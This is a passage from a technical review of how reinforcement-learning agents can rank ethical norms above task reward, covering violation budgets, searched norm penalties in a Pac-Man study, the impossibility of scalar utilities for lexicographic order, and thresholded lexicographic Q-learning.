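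If the budget equals the lowest attainable violation count, only policies with that count are allowed, and the one with the highest task reward is the norm-optimal policy. But the designer has to know that count beforehand. The guarantee that Calvo-Fullana and co-authors prove also assumes that some policy does strictly better than every constraint requires, and no policy can do so under this budget. For a robot with a budget of 0, the multiplier can rise but never fall, because no policy has fewer than zero violations. It stops rising once it is above 4 and the robot keeps to the road, but any accidental violation pushes it up again.

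Unlike a ranking, a budget sets a minimum standard. If the budget is below the lowest attainable count of violations, no policy satisfies it. A linear program would then have no solution, while a lexicographic learner would still return the policy with the fewest violations. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable and advise developers to reconsider its moral implications.

A learner with a multiplier does not report that a budget is impossible to meet. If every route has at least 0.1 expected violations and the budget is 0.05, the multiplier rises in every round without limit. Once it passes the smallest sufficient penalty weight, a learner that always finds the best policy for the current multiplier settles on the norm-optimal policy. It then in effect ranks norms strictly above task reward, and the only sign that the budget was impossible is that the multiplier keeps growing.

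### A tolerance for neglected duties

Svegliato and colleagues tested a limit on neglected duties in a simulated self-driving car. The car neglects its duty to drive smoothly when it goes slowly in light pedestrian traffic, and its duty to drive carefully when it speeds or drives at normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. Each neglected duty adds a penalty, and the expected total penalty must stay within a tolerance.

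On one trip, the car's loss on the navigation task, compared with a car under no ethical constraint, was 16.07% with a tolerance of 3, 11.96% with a tolerance of 6, and 7.91% with a tolerance of 9. With the highest tolerance, the car chose at random, as the robot did with its coin toss, between driving faster on the first road and adjusting its speed to the traffic.

In a small user study, seven planning and robotics experts had to make the car obey a set of rules, including one that allowed a certain kind of fast driving at most once per trip in expectation. When they set duties and a tolerance, every policy was optimal for the task and met the requirements. When they edited the reward function instead, most policies were suboptimal or failed to meet the requirements, and the work took an average of 45 minutes, compared with 24 using duties and a tolerance. The comparison was tilted towards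 the tolerance method because one of the rules was already a budget, but it is still decent evidence that people find it hard to turn a limit on violations into a penalty by hand.

### Searching for penalties

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler keep a single reward and choose a separate penalty for each norm. The ordered restraining bolts of 2025 calculated these penalties from a convex hull, which took up to 256 GB of memory for two norms in a fairly small environment. For larger environments, Neufeld and colleagues search for the penalties instead:

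1. A search program picks a penalty between 50 and 5,000 for each norm.
2. A learner trains five policies with these penalties subtracted from its reward.
3. Each policy plays 1,000 games, which give an average score and violation count.
4. A formula combines the averages into one number, and the program uses the results so far to pick the next penalties.
5. After 100 trials, the designer keeps the penalties with the highest number.

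The formula softens the ranking. If $J_{\max}$ is the highest possible score and $N_i^{\max}$ the largest possible number of violations of norm $i$, it is

$$\zeta(\pi)=\frac{J(\pi)}{J_{\max}}+\sum_i b^{\,w_i}\left(1-\frac{N_i(\pi)}{N_i^{\max}}\right)$$

Each norm has a rank $w_i$. More important norms have higher ranks, and two norms can share a rank. The base $b$ sets how much more weight a norm gets for each step up in rank. At $b=1$, every norm and the score have the same weight. A theorem of Sherali and Soyster implies that a large enough $b$ reproduces a strict ranking.

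With $b=10$, a norm is worth ten times as much as one a rank below it. Suppose the higher norm is a deadline that Pac-Man can miss once per game, and the lower one forbids eating orange ghosts, of which he can eat two. A rise of one percentage point in missed deadlines is acceptable if he eats more than 0.2 fewer orange ghosts per game. With $b=2$, the drop only has to be more than 0.04. With $b=100$, even the largest possible drop, from two ghosts to none, would only offset the rise. These figures ignore any change in the game score.

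### Results in Pac-Man

The maze measures 5 by 18 squares and contains 55 food pellets, two ghosts and two power pellets. Neufeld and colleagues wrote six sets of norms, which they call norm bases:

| Norm base | Norms |
|---|---|
| Vegan | Eat no ghosts |
| Vegetarian | Eat no ghosts, but blue ones are permitted |
| Hungry | Eat a ghost before the score reaches 100 |
| HungryVegan | Hungry and Vegan together, with Hungry ranked higher |
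| HungryVegetarian | Hungry and Vegetarian together, with Hungry ranked higher |
| HungryPenaltyVegan | HungryVegan, plus a duty to stop for one turn after eating a ghost |

They used two learning algorithms: DQN, which estimates Q-values with a neural network, and PPO, a policy-gradient method. Each search used whichever algorithm had done better in preliminary tests, with $b=10$. The best result of 100 trials is partly luck, which makes retraining important. They then trained 20 new policies with the chosen penalties and tested each over 10,000 games.

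DQN agents without norms ate an average of 3.71 ghosts a game and scored 1,490. Under the Vegan norm, they ate 0.0089 and scored 869. The score fell because the agents lost the ghost bonuses, not because they played worse. Ghosts are worth 200 points each, so the agents without norms earned about 742 points from ghosts and 748 from the rest of the game. The Vegan agents earned about 867 from the rest of the game and won more often (93.1% of games, up from 84.2%). PPO reduced violations further, to 0.0048 a game, with a score of 839.

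The Vegetarian results show over-compliance by the PPO agents, which ate only 0.73 blue ghosts a game, down from 1.82 without norms. DQN agents ate 1.90, slightly more than without norms. Neufeld and colleagues think PPO had more trouble telling the ghosts apart using the features they gave it.

In HungryVegan the norms conflict, because Pac-Man has to eat a ghost by the deadline and must not eat any. The two algorithms behaved very differently:

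| Norm base | Algorithm | Deadline missed | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HungryVegan | DQN | 40.6% | 0.09 | 18.1% | 44 |
| HungryVegan | PPO | 3.6% | 1.03 | 81.7% | 909 |
| HungryVegetarian | DQN | 17.3% | 0.21 | 89.4% | 1,223 |
| HungryVegetarian | PPO | 4.8% | 0.40 | 86.4% | 1,194 |
| HungryPenaltyVegan | DQN | 11.9% | 0.86 | 77.4% | 856 |
| HungryPenaltyVegan | PPO | 3.3% | 1.10 | 90.0% | 1,030 |

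PPO followed the ranking. It ate about one ghost per game, the fewest that satisfy the higher norm, and then kept playing. DQN missed the deadline in 40.6% of games and ate a ghost in at most 9.3%, so it violated neither norm in about half of its games. This is possible only if its score never reached 100 in those games and the deadline never arrived. Like Alcaraz's taxi, which waited for an exception to the speed limit, DQN committed no violation in those games, but it may simply have lost early.

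The comparison is somewhat unfair to DQN, since the search had tuned the HungryVegan penalties for PPO. DQN had already done worse in the preliminary tests, but it handled the same conflict much better with the different penalties in HungryPenaltyVegan. A penalty found by the search may therefore suit only the algorithm used in the search, while a weight from ethical embedding works for any algorithm that finds an optimal policy.

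Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN agents on images of the game. These agents ate an average of 0.0009 ghosts per game under the Vegan norm, but training failed to produce good policies for the norm bases whose norms conflict. The penalty for missing the deadline arrives long after the agent passes up a ghost, which makes the link between the two hard to learn.

For the two simplest norm bases, the paper compares its agents with published results for two methods that correct a learner's choices with a logic-based planner. With the better method, OFTEN-DeepRL, the agent ate an average of 0.06 ghosts per game under the Vegan norm and scored 825. Neither method ranks its objectives, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether a soft ranking works better than a strict one.

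### Choosing the base

The evidence for a soft ranking comes mainly from a sensitivity analysis of HungryVegetarian. Neufeld and colleagues took the results of the search with $b=10$ and recalculated which penalties would have been chosen for other values of $b$. Raising $b$, which makes the ranking stricter, only marginally improved compliance with the deadline, the higher-priority norm, while violations of the Vegetarian norm rose significantly. The game score also rose, because eating more orange ghosts earns points. This supports a smaller $b$ in this maze, though the analysis covers a single pair of norms and uses projected results without training new agents for each $b$.

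One objection is that the designer now has to choose both the formula and $b$, just as a designer has to choose a budget. A main reason for ranking norms strictly was to avoid setting an exchange rate, and the soft ranking requires one again. Neufeld and colleagues reply that a strict order often can't describe the behaviour people want, and that a metric defined by the user can. Their sensitivity analysis strengthens this reply, because a designer can compare measured results for several values of $b$ before choosing one.

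This is better than guessing a penalty in advance, but $b$ is still harder to judge than a budget because its meaning depends on the largest possible number of violations. If extra power pellets let Pac-Man eat four orange ghosts instead of two, each ghost eaten would count half as much relative to a missed deadline with the same $b$. A city council could debate a limit of one violation per 1,000 deliveries without knowing how the formula works.

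### What the search gives up

Ethical embedding comes with a proof that every optimal policy is norm-optimal, but the search does not. Nothing shows that the search's 100 trials include good penalties, let alone the best ones. The older restraining bolts also lacked a guarantee that optimal policies minimise violations, which AIhub lists among their weaknesses. Neufeld and colleagues tested the search on the small trading game from their earlier papers, where they could calculate the penalties. It found penalties that differed from the calculated ones but led to the same policy, which is reassuring, though only for a game of that size.

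The search was also limited because it included no penalty above 5,000. The formula is itself a weighted sum, so it implies a penalty for each norm. With $b=10$ and the highest possible score of 1,795, the implied penalty for one missed deadline in HungryVegetarian is 100 × 1,795 = 179,500 points. Such a large penalty might make learning unstable, so the cap may well be sensible, but the search doesn't show whether a penalty above 5,000 would have worked better.

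Chance also affects which penalties the search chooses. Neufeld and colleagues retrained DQN on HungryVegetarian with an alternative set of penalties, and it missed the deadline in 7.8% of games and ate 0.05 orange ghosts per game, compared with 17.3% and 0.21 for the chosen set. At $b=10$, the formula gives about 103 for the alternative set and 92 for the chosen one. Five policies per trial were probably too few to rank the candidates reliably. Training more would be slow, since training one policy for 20 million steps takes about five hours on a single processor core, and a full search with such policies already takes about 2,500 hours.

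The formula also uses averages, so a set of penalties that produces four excellent policies and one bad one can score higher than a set that produces five good ones. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) describes a similar search that penalises variance. The penalty made the performance of trained policies much more consistent, with similar or better average results. A search for norm penalties could also penalise variance.

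The designer gives up a proof about optimal policies and gets measurements of the agents that training produces. Each figure in the Pac-Man table is an average over 200,000 games, so it is a precise estimate for those 20 policies in that maze. The designer has to measure again for a new maze or a newly trained network.

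## Whether a single reward can express strict priority

Ethical embedding guarantees norm-optimal policies with a single large enough weight, even though economists use lexicographic preferences as the standard example of preferences that no single number can represent. The two results are compatible because the weight only has to reproduce the strict ranking's best policy in one finite environment. It can't reproduce how the ranking orders all the other policies, and it may select the wrong policy in a different environment.

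### Debreu's result

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez (2024), in *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, credit the economist Gérard Debreu with proving that no utility function represents the lexicographic order. This rules out every formula, including weighted sums.

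The delivery robot illustrates the standard argument. Suppose the robot crosses the lawn with probability $p$, so its expected violation count is $p$. If it stays at the depot the rest of the time, its average task reward is $9p$. If it takes the long route instead, the average is $5+4p$. Both policies have the same expected violation count, but the second earns more for any $p$ below 1. A utility function must therefore give the second policy a higher number, which leaves a gap between the two numbers for each such $p$.

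1. Every gap contains a fraction, because there is a fraction between any two different numbers.
2. The gaps for different values of $p$ can't overlap. A policy with fewer expected violations always ranks higher, so the whole gap for a lower $p$ lies above the gap for a higher one.
3. Each value of $p$ would therefore need a fraction of its own. But there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such utility function exists.

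The argument relies on expected violations varying continuously, but in any single delivery the robot commits a whole number of violations. If the task reward always lies between 0 and 9, a penalty weight of 10 ranks individual deliveries exactly as a strict ranking would, because avoiding one violation is worth more than any possible gain in task reward.

The weighted sum and strict priority stop agreeing once the robot has to weigh probabilities. With a weight of 10, a 10% chance of a violation lowers the expected score by 1, so the robot accepts that chance for more than 1 point of extra task reward. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, distinguishes applying a utility function to average results, which suits a commuter who makes the same trip every day, from averaging the utilities of individual results, which suits a patient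 who gets only one treatment. The two methods give the same answer for a weighted sum, so switching between them doesn't restore strict priority.

### The continuity axiom

Expected utility theory studies choices between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences between lotteries amount to maximising the expected value of a single number if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, set them out as follows:

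- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

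A strict ranking satisfies the first three axioms but violates continuity. For the delivery robot, taking the long route ranks above staying at the depot, which ranks above crossing the lawn. Continuity requires some mixture of the long route and the lawn to tie with staying at the depot. No mixture does, because even a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the lawn puts the mixture below staying, and a mixture with no chance of crossing is just the long route, which ranks above staying.

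Any penalty weight that ranks the three options in this order makes some random mix of the long route and the lawn exactly as good as staying at the depot. With a weight of 14, the long route scores 5, the depot 0 and the lawn −5, so the tie comes when the robot picks between the route and the lawn by a fair coin toss. With a weight of 1,009, the lawn scores −1,000, and the tie comes when the robot crosses the lawn in one delivery out of 201. Raising the weight further lowers this probability but never makes it zero.

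Shakerinava and colleagues build on Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem. Preferences that satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but not continuity can still be represented by expected utility, with each utility a list of numbers compared lexicographically. A designer who accepts those three axioms therefore has only two choices, a single number or a lexicographic list.

### Why a finite weight is enough in a finite environment

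If an agent finds the optimal policy, the reward only has to rank the right policy first. As in the existence proof for ethical embedding, a finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so the largest ratio of extra task reward to extra violations between any two of them is finite. Any penalty weight on violations above that ratio is enough.

A weight large enough to rule out every deterministic rival also rules out the randomised ones, even though there are infinitely many of them and they can add arbitrarily few expected violations. Their extra reward shrinks in proportion to the violations they add. If the robot crosses the lawn with probability $p$ and otherwise takes the long route, it adds $p$ expected violations and gains $4p$ in expected reward, so the ratio is 4 however small $p$ is. More generally, the expected totals of a randomised policy are weighted averages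 of the totals of deterministic policies, and averaging can't produce a ratio above the largest one.

*Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (Sherali and Soyster, 1983) gives the general form of this result for linear problems. In a linear problem, the options form a region with flat sides and a finite number of corners, which play the same role as the deterministic policies. The lowest objective gets a weight of 1, the next $b$, the next $b^2$ and so on. If $b$ is large enough, the weighted sum has the same optimum as the strict ranking.

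Suppose that avoiding injuries ranks above avoiding trespasses, which ranks above the task. The robot has three routes:

| Route | Injuries | Trespasses | Task reward | Score | Score at $b=3$ | Score at $b=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 5 | $5-3b$ | −4 | −10 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 7 | $7-4b$ | −5 | −13 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 9 | $9-b^2$ | 0 | −16 |

The strict ranking selects route A. Route A outscores B if $b$ is above 2, but it outscores C only if $b$ is above 4. With $b=3$, the robot would choose C, injuring someone to avoid three trespasses and earn 4 more points.

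Neufeld and colleagues state the theorem without limiting it to linear problems. It applies to their Pac-Man maze, which has finitely many states and actions, but it fails for some problems with infinitely many options.

### When no weight is large enough

Suppose a robot can drive at any speed $v$ from 0 to 1, earning a task reward of $v$ and causing $v^2$ expected collisions. If $n$ is the expected number of collisions, the reward is $\sqrt n$. A strict ranking with collisions first keeps the robot still. With a penalty weight $w$, the robot maximises

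$$\sqrt n-wn$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of collisions:

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt n}-w=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n=\frac{1}{4w^2}$$

The optimal expected number of collisions is never zero, however large the weight $w$. It is 0.01 at a weight of 5 and 0.0001 at a weight of 50. The robot's score at the optimum is $1/(4w)$, which is always higher than the 0 it would get for standing still. The finite-policy argument fails because the reward per expected collision is $\sqrt n/n=1/\sqrt n$, which grows without limit as $n$ approaches zero.

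If the robot can only choose speeds in steps of 0.01, a large enough weight exists again. The slowest nonzero speed earns 0.01 and adds 0.0001 collisions, so any weight above 0.01/0.0001 = 100 keeps the robot still. Halving the step size doubles the weight required.

A continuous choice doesn't always cause this problem. Shakerinava and colleagues give an example in which an agent has to reach a target near an unsafe region. The lexicographic path goes around the region, while the path under a penalty cuts through it to save distance. A larger penalty may prevent this, depending on the region's shape. Suppose the safe path follows two sides of a square lawn. Leaving the edge $d$ metres before the corner and rejoining it $d$ metres after saves about $0.59d$ metres and puts about $1.41d$ metres of the path on the grass. This saves about 0.41 metres per metre of grass for any $d$, and an uneven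 cut saves less per metre. A penalty above 0.41 per metre therefore keeps the agent off the lawn.

The square-root example disproves the claim that a large enough penalty always exists. It is weaker as a practical objection to penalties, because with a weight of 500 the robot causes an average of one collision per million trips, and some designers would prefer that to a robot that never moves.

### The best policy and the whole ordering

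Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, distinguish two senses in which a reward can express a task. In the weaker sense, the reward only has to make the desired policy optimal. Some reward can always do this if the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. In the stronger sense, the reward has to rank all policies correctly.

They prove that a single reward can express a multi-objective task in the stronger sense only if the task is a weighted sum of the separate rewards. The result resembles a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. He showed that if a group's preferences follow expected utility theory, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of theirs. A lexicographic order is not a weighted sum, except in degenerate cases, such as when two rewards always rank policies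 the same way.

The delivery robot again shows the difference:

| Policy | Strict rank | Score at weight 5 | Score at weight 10 | Score at weight 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Stay at the depot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long route, but cross the lawn in 1% of deliveries | 3 | 4.99 | 4.94 | −4.96 |
| Always cross the lawn | 4 | 4 | −1 | −991 |

All three weights put the long route first. Only a weight of 1,000 puts all four policies in the right order, but even with that weight, a policy that crosses the lawn in 0.1% of deliveries would score about 4, above the depot's 0. For any weight above 4, a policy with a small enough chance of crossing outscores the depot, although the strict ranking puts the depot higher.

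Skalse and Abate care about the whole ordering because learners in complex environments rarely find the optimal policy, so the reward should also rank the imperfect policies that training may produce. This is a good reason to want more than the right optimum, but most designers don't need the whole ordering, which includes comparisons between terrible policies that no competent learner would end up with. A weight well above the minimum gives some of the protection Skalse and Abate want, because it also limits how many extra violations a nearly optimal policy can commit.

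They also suggest an intuitive reason why a single reward falls short. Some multi-objective tasks require the agent to remember what it has already earned. An agent maximising the lower of two totals, for example, has to track which total is behind. This does not explain the lexicographic case, because a strict ranking with ordinary discounting always has an optimal policy that needs no memory.

Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez illustrate the same gap with three actions that earn (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where the first number has priority. The function $10x+y$ ranks them correctly, with scores of 10, 1 and 11. They then argue that no weighted sum can correctly rank every mixture of the first two actions. This step is mistaken, although their overall conclusion is right. Taking the first action with probability $p$ and the second otherwise scores $9p+1$, which correctly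 rises with $p$. The function fails for a different mixture, which takes the third action with probability 0.95 and the second otherwise. This mixture earns (0.95, 1) on average and scores 10.5, more than the first action's 10, although the strict ranking puts the first action higher.

A utility function is quasi-representative if it has the same best policies as a preference ordering in a given environment, whether or not it ranks the other policies correctly. Such a function provably exists in a finite environment if the preferences are complete and transitive and there is a best result from every state. Lexicographic orders meet these conditions. But the proof builds the function by giving positive numbers to the best results and 0 to everything else, so a designer would have to solve the problem before writing the utility function. Ethical embedding is much more useful because it produces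 an ordinary reward that a standard algorithm can learn from.

A designer might try to get closer to strict priority with a nonlinear utility function, but this can make the agent's plans inconsistent. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give an example with the utility function

$$u(x,y)=\sqrt{x^2+1}+\frac{y}{20}$$

The agent first receives (1, 0) and then chooses between (2, 20) and (3, 1). The possible totals are (3, 20) and (4, 1), with utilities of about 4.16 and 4.17, so the agent initially plans to take the second option. After the first step, only the remaining rewards count. Their utilities are about 3.24 and 3.21, so the agent now prefers the first option. No policy is best from both states. A continuous utility function guarantees a best policy from each state separately, but these policies may conflict, as they do here. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that some policy is always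 best from every state if the utility function is a weighted sum or a strictly increasing function of one.

### Using the same weight in another environment

However large the weight $w$, there could be another town where a shortcut causes one violation but earns $w+1$ more than the compliant route, so the robot would take the shortcut. A strict ranking would not need to be changed for the new town, although the robot would still have to learn its way around.

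Skalse and Abate make a similar point about tasks that depend on what the agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". Each environment has an ordinary reward that expresses such a task, but in general no single reward does so in every environment. The designer therefore needs detailed knowledge of the environment to write the reward. They argue that this defeats much of the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant for environments the designer does not know. The same objection applies to a penalty weight that the designer has to calculate from a full model.

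Shakerinava and colleagues concede that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. One weight on violations can also cover a whole class of environments. Suppose that task values never differ by more than 100, and that any deterministic policy with more violations than the norm-optimal one has at least 0.001 more. The ratio of the difference in task value to the difference in violations then can't exceed 100/0.001, so any weight above 100,000 is enough in every such environment. The designer has to know both limits, and the weight may be so large that it makes learning harder.

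### Axioms for ranked rewards

Hausner's theorem covers single choices, but a reinforcement learner makes a series of them. Shakerinava and colleagues extend the theorem to sequences of events by adding an axiom called memorylessness, which says that an event either leaves the agent's preferences about the future unchanged or makes the agent indifferent to everything that follows. The result is an MDP with a list of rewards that the agent compares lexicographically.

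The theorem doesn't determine how many rewards the list needs. To get exactly two, Shakerinava and colleagues add a "Safety First" axiom about an unsafe outcome that is infinitely bad. Any lottery with a chance of this outcome, however small, is worse than every lottery without it. They also assume that preferences among safe lotteries satisfy continuity. The first number in the utility, $u_1$, is then minus the probability of the unsafe outcome, and the second, $u_2$, measures ordinary reward. If a safe event $e$ that does not end the run comes before a sequence $\tau$, the utilities are

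$$u_1(e\cdot\tau)=u_1(\tau),\qquad u_2(e\cdot\tau)=\left(1+u_1(\tau)\right)r(e)+\gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau)$$

Here $r(e)$ is the reward for the event and $\gamma(e)$ is its discount factor. The factor $1+u_1(\tau)$ is the probability that the rest of the run is safe. If the robot earns 5 for a delivery and then has a 10% chance of causing an unsafe event on the way home, the delivery counts for 4.5.

The axiom suits a catastrophe better than a norm that the agent can violate repeatedly. Once an unsafe event has happened, nothing that follows affects the utility, so the agent has no reason to avoid a second one. The more general theorem also allows a norm reward of −1 for each violation, which gives the agent a reason to avoid further violations.

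Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that a finite MDP with ranked rewards has a deterministic policy that is best from every state, as an ordinary MDP does. The proof requires a discount factor below 1 for every objective. Their safety utility does not discount the probability of an unsafe outcome, so the theorem does not directly cover it.

A violation budget lacks this property because it violates independence as well as continuity. With a budget of 0.5 violations, the robot prefers tossing a coin between the lawn and the long route to always taking the long route, because the coin toss earns 7 on average and the long route earns 5. Independence would then require it to prefer always crossing the lawn, but that exceeds the budget, so it prefers the long route. A strict ranking violates only continuity, so the agent never needs to randomize.

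### The reward hypothesis

The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, is that goals amount to maximising the expected total of a single reward. Michael Bowling and others have since worked out that it needs the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern and a condition on how preferences extend over time. The hypothesis holds for any agent whose preferences satisfy all five, but it does not cover a strict ranking, which violates continuity, one of the original four axioms.

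Defenders of a single reward can respond that people seldom want strict priority. Shakerinava and colleagues partly agree, saying that lexicographic objectives are appropriate only when trade-offs are ruled out, which may be less common in practice. Whether a reasonable agent should satisfy continuity is a question for moral philosophy as well as computer science.

In simulation, a single reward can also always express strict priority in principle, because a simulator on a digital computer with fixed memory has a finite number of states and actions. Some weight is therefore large enough, although it may be impossible to calculate that weight or train an agent with it.

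Practical algorithms for strict rankings also don't fully enforce the lexicographic order. With a tolerance of 0.01, the Q-learner of Skalse and colleagues accepts a 0.5% chance of a violation for any gain in task reward above 0.01. An agent with a penalty weight of 1,000 would accept the same chance only for a gain of more than 5 points.

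## Whether thresholds can be learned reliably

Skalse and colleagues' learner has a small tolerance for errors in its estimates. Some designers want a larger margin. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, argue that a strict order can be too rigid because it rules out a large cost reduction even when the extra risk is minimal.

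The margin can be a threshold, which is a fixed limit, or slack, which is an allowance relative to the best attainable result. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, use a journey as an example. A traveller who has to arrive within 30 minutes has a threshold, and one who accepts a trip up to 20% slower than the fastest possible has slack. For the delivery robot, a threshold of 0.5 expected violations stays the same whatever the lowest attainable count is. A slack of 0.5 allows 0.6 expected violations if that count is 0.1, and 2.5 if it is 2.

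Both are easy to state but hard to learn, because Q-learning estimates an action's value from what comes after it, while the designer usually intends the margin to cover the whole run.

### Clipped values and acceptable actions

The 1998 algorithm of Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári can also use thresholds, and researchers call this version thresholded lexicographic Q-learning. It treats all values above the threshold $h_i$ for objective $i$ as equal by clipping them:

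$$\hat Q_i(s,a)=\min\left(h_i,\;Q_i(s,a)\right)$$

A norm value is minus the expected number of violations, so a threshold of −0.5 permits half an expected violation. Suppose the delivery robot has three actions:

| Action | Norm value | Clipped norm value | Task value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the road | −0.1 | −0.5 | 5 |
| Cut the corner of the lawn | −0.4 | −0.5 | 7 |
| Cross the middle of the lawn | −0.9 | −0.9 | 9 |

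The road and the corner have the highest clipped value, so the learner keeps both. It then compares them on the task, which has no threshold, and cuts the corner. With several norms, it applies one filter per norm in order of priority, as under a strict ranking.

If the three norm values were −0.6, −0.7 and −0.9, no action would reach the threshold, and the robot would take the road because its value is closest to the threshold.

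### What thresholds and slack guarantee

An absolute threshold guarantees nothing about the whole run. Li and Czarnecki (2018) warn in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the resulting policies "can be arbitrarily bad", even if some other policy would meet the threshold from every state. Suppose the robot makes ten decisions per delivery, and each offers a shortcut with a 40% chance of a violation. The norm's Q-value assumes the robot will avoid violations afterwards, so each shortcut appears to lead to only 0.4 violations in total. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot takes all ten shortcuts and averages four violations per delivery.

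If slack lets each decision fall short of the best norm value by at most $\delta$, the shortfall over the whole run is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, the same limit that applies to the tolerance in a strict ranking. To allow at most half an extra violation in total with a discount factor of 0.99, the designer therefore has to set the slack per decision to 0.5 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.005. But the robot could then never take a shortcut with a 50% chance of a violation, even though the designer meant to allow one.

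Tercan and Prabhu make the same complaint about Wray and colleagues' planning algorithm. It provably converges to the desired policy if the slack is small enough, but slack that small is generally too tight to express what people want. In *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray and Zilberstein (2015) extend the approach to agents that can't observe the full state, but also prove correctness only "within strong slack bounds". Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein ignored the bounds. According to Tercan and Prabhu, they accepted that this voids the guarantee but claimed the algorithm can still be useful in practice.

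### Violations that have already happened

Ordinary Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation. This works only if the best continuation from a state is the same however the agent got there. A threshold breaks this condition because past violations reduce the amount still allowed.

Suppose the robot must first pass through a narrow gate, where it damages a hedge half the time whatever it does. It then either goes round a lawn, which earns a reward of 1 with no violation, or crosses it, which earns 3 with one violation. The designer allows one expected violation per delivery.

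| Policy | Expected violations | Most violations in one delivery | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go round | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Cross only if the hedge is intact | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Toss a coin | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Always cross | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |

A learner that judges only future violations always crosses the lawn, because crossing earns more than going round and adds one violation, which meets the threshold. The total then averages 1.5 violations per delivery, which exceeds the allowance. A policy that remembers what happened at the hedge commits exactly one violation in every delivery. Tossing a coin to decide whether to cross needs no memory and gives the same averages, but a quarter of the deliveries have two violations.

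Slack doesn't help here. With a slack of 1 per decision the robot always crosses, and with any slack below 1 it always goes round.

The clipped values cause a further error, because the 1998 algorithm also uses them to update its estimates:

$$\hat Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow\min\left(h_i,\;r_i+\gamma\max_{a'\in A_{i-1}(s')}\hat Q_i(s',a')\right)$$

Suppose the threshold is −1, there is no discounting, and an action causes one certain violation with none afterwards. The action's true value is −1, so it is acceptable. But the learner has already clipped the value of the violation-free future from 0 to −1, so it estimates the action's value as −2 and rejects it. Li and Czarnecki trace this error to a step in the derivation where the algorithm treats an inequality as an equality.

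### Recording past violations in the state

The usual fix is to include the violations so far in the state. In the gate example, "at the lawn with a damaged hedge" and "at the lawn with an intact hedge" become separate states, and the robot can learn a different action for each.

With discounting, the state also has to include the time. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, believe they were the first to identify this requirement for multi-objective Q-learning. Suppose the robot has half a violation left in its allowance and a discount factor of 0.9. A violation at step 2 counts as 0.81, which exceeds the allowance, but a violation at step 10 counts as 0.35, which doesn't. The right action may therefore depend on the time, even if the robot's location and record of violations are the same.

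Tercan and Prabhu show how to turn such a problem into an ordinary MDP. In their example, a driver has a fixed budget for tolls and wants to reach the most enjoyable destination within it. The new state is the current city and the money left. On arrival, the reward is the enjoyment of the destination if the driver stayed within budget, and otherwise a penalty proportional to the overspend. They prove that this single reward ranks individual trips exactly as the thresholded order does, so standard algorithms and their convergence proofs apply.

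The repair enlarges the state space. If a robot has 1,000 states, counting up to ten violations of one norm raises the total to 11,000, and doing so for three norms raises it to over 1.3 million. Tercan and Prabhu add that the new reward may be hard to learn from. Until the driver has learned to stay within the budget, every arrival brings a penalty, so it may learn never to arrive.

With several thresholds, the designer may also have to search for a combination the agent can meet. The designer could add thresholds in order of importance until the agent fails. But if a training run fails, the designer can't tell whether the combination is impossible or the agent needed more time.

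### When the agent's own record is not enough

A record of the current run is enough for the agent if the threshold applies to each run separately. If the threshold applies to the average over many runs, the agent may also need to know about runs that went differently.

*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the problem in a small simulation called Space Traders. A ship flies to another planet and back, with three ways to make each flight. The goal is to find the fastest policy that succeeds on at least 88% of trips.

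| Way to fly | Chance of success | Average time out | Average time back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 |

The best policy is to fly out directly and return indirectly, which succeeds in 90% of trips and has an average time of 14.5. But once the ship has reached the other planet, a direct return has a 90% chance of success and is faster than an indirect one, so the learner chooses it. The learner then has to fly out indirectly to keep the success rate for the whole trip above 88%. This policy also succeeds in 90% of trips, but its average time is 19.9.

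The success record doesn't correct the mistake, because every ship that reaches the other planet has a record of 0, whichever way it came. Ships that fail on a direct outward flight never get there. To correct the mistake, the learner would need to know that one trip in ten had already failed.

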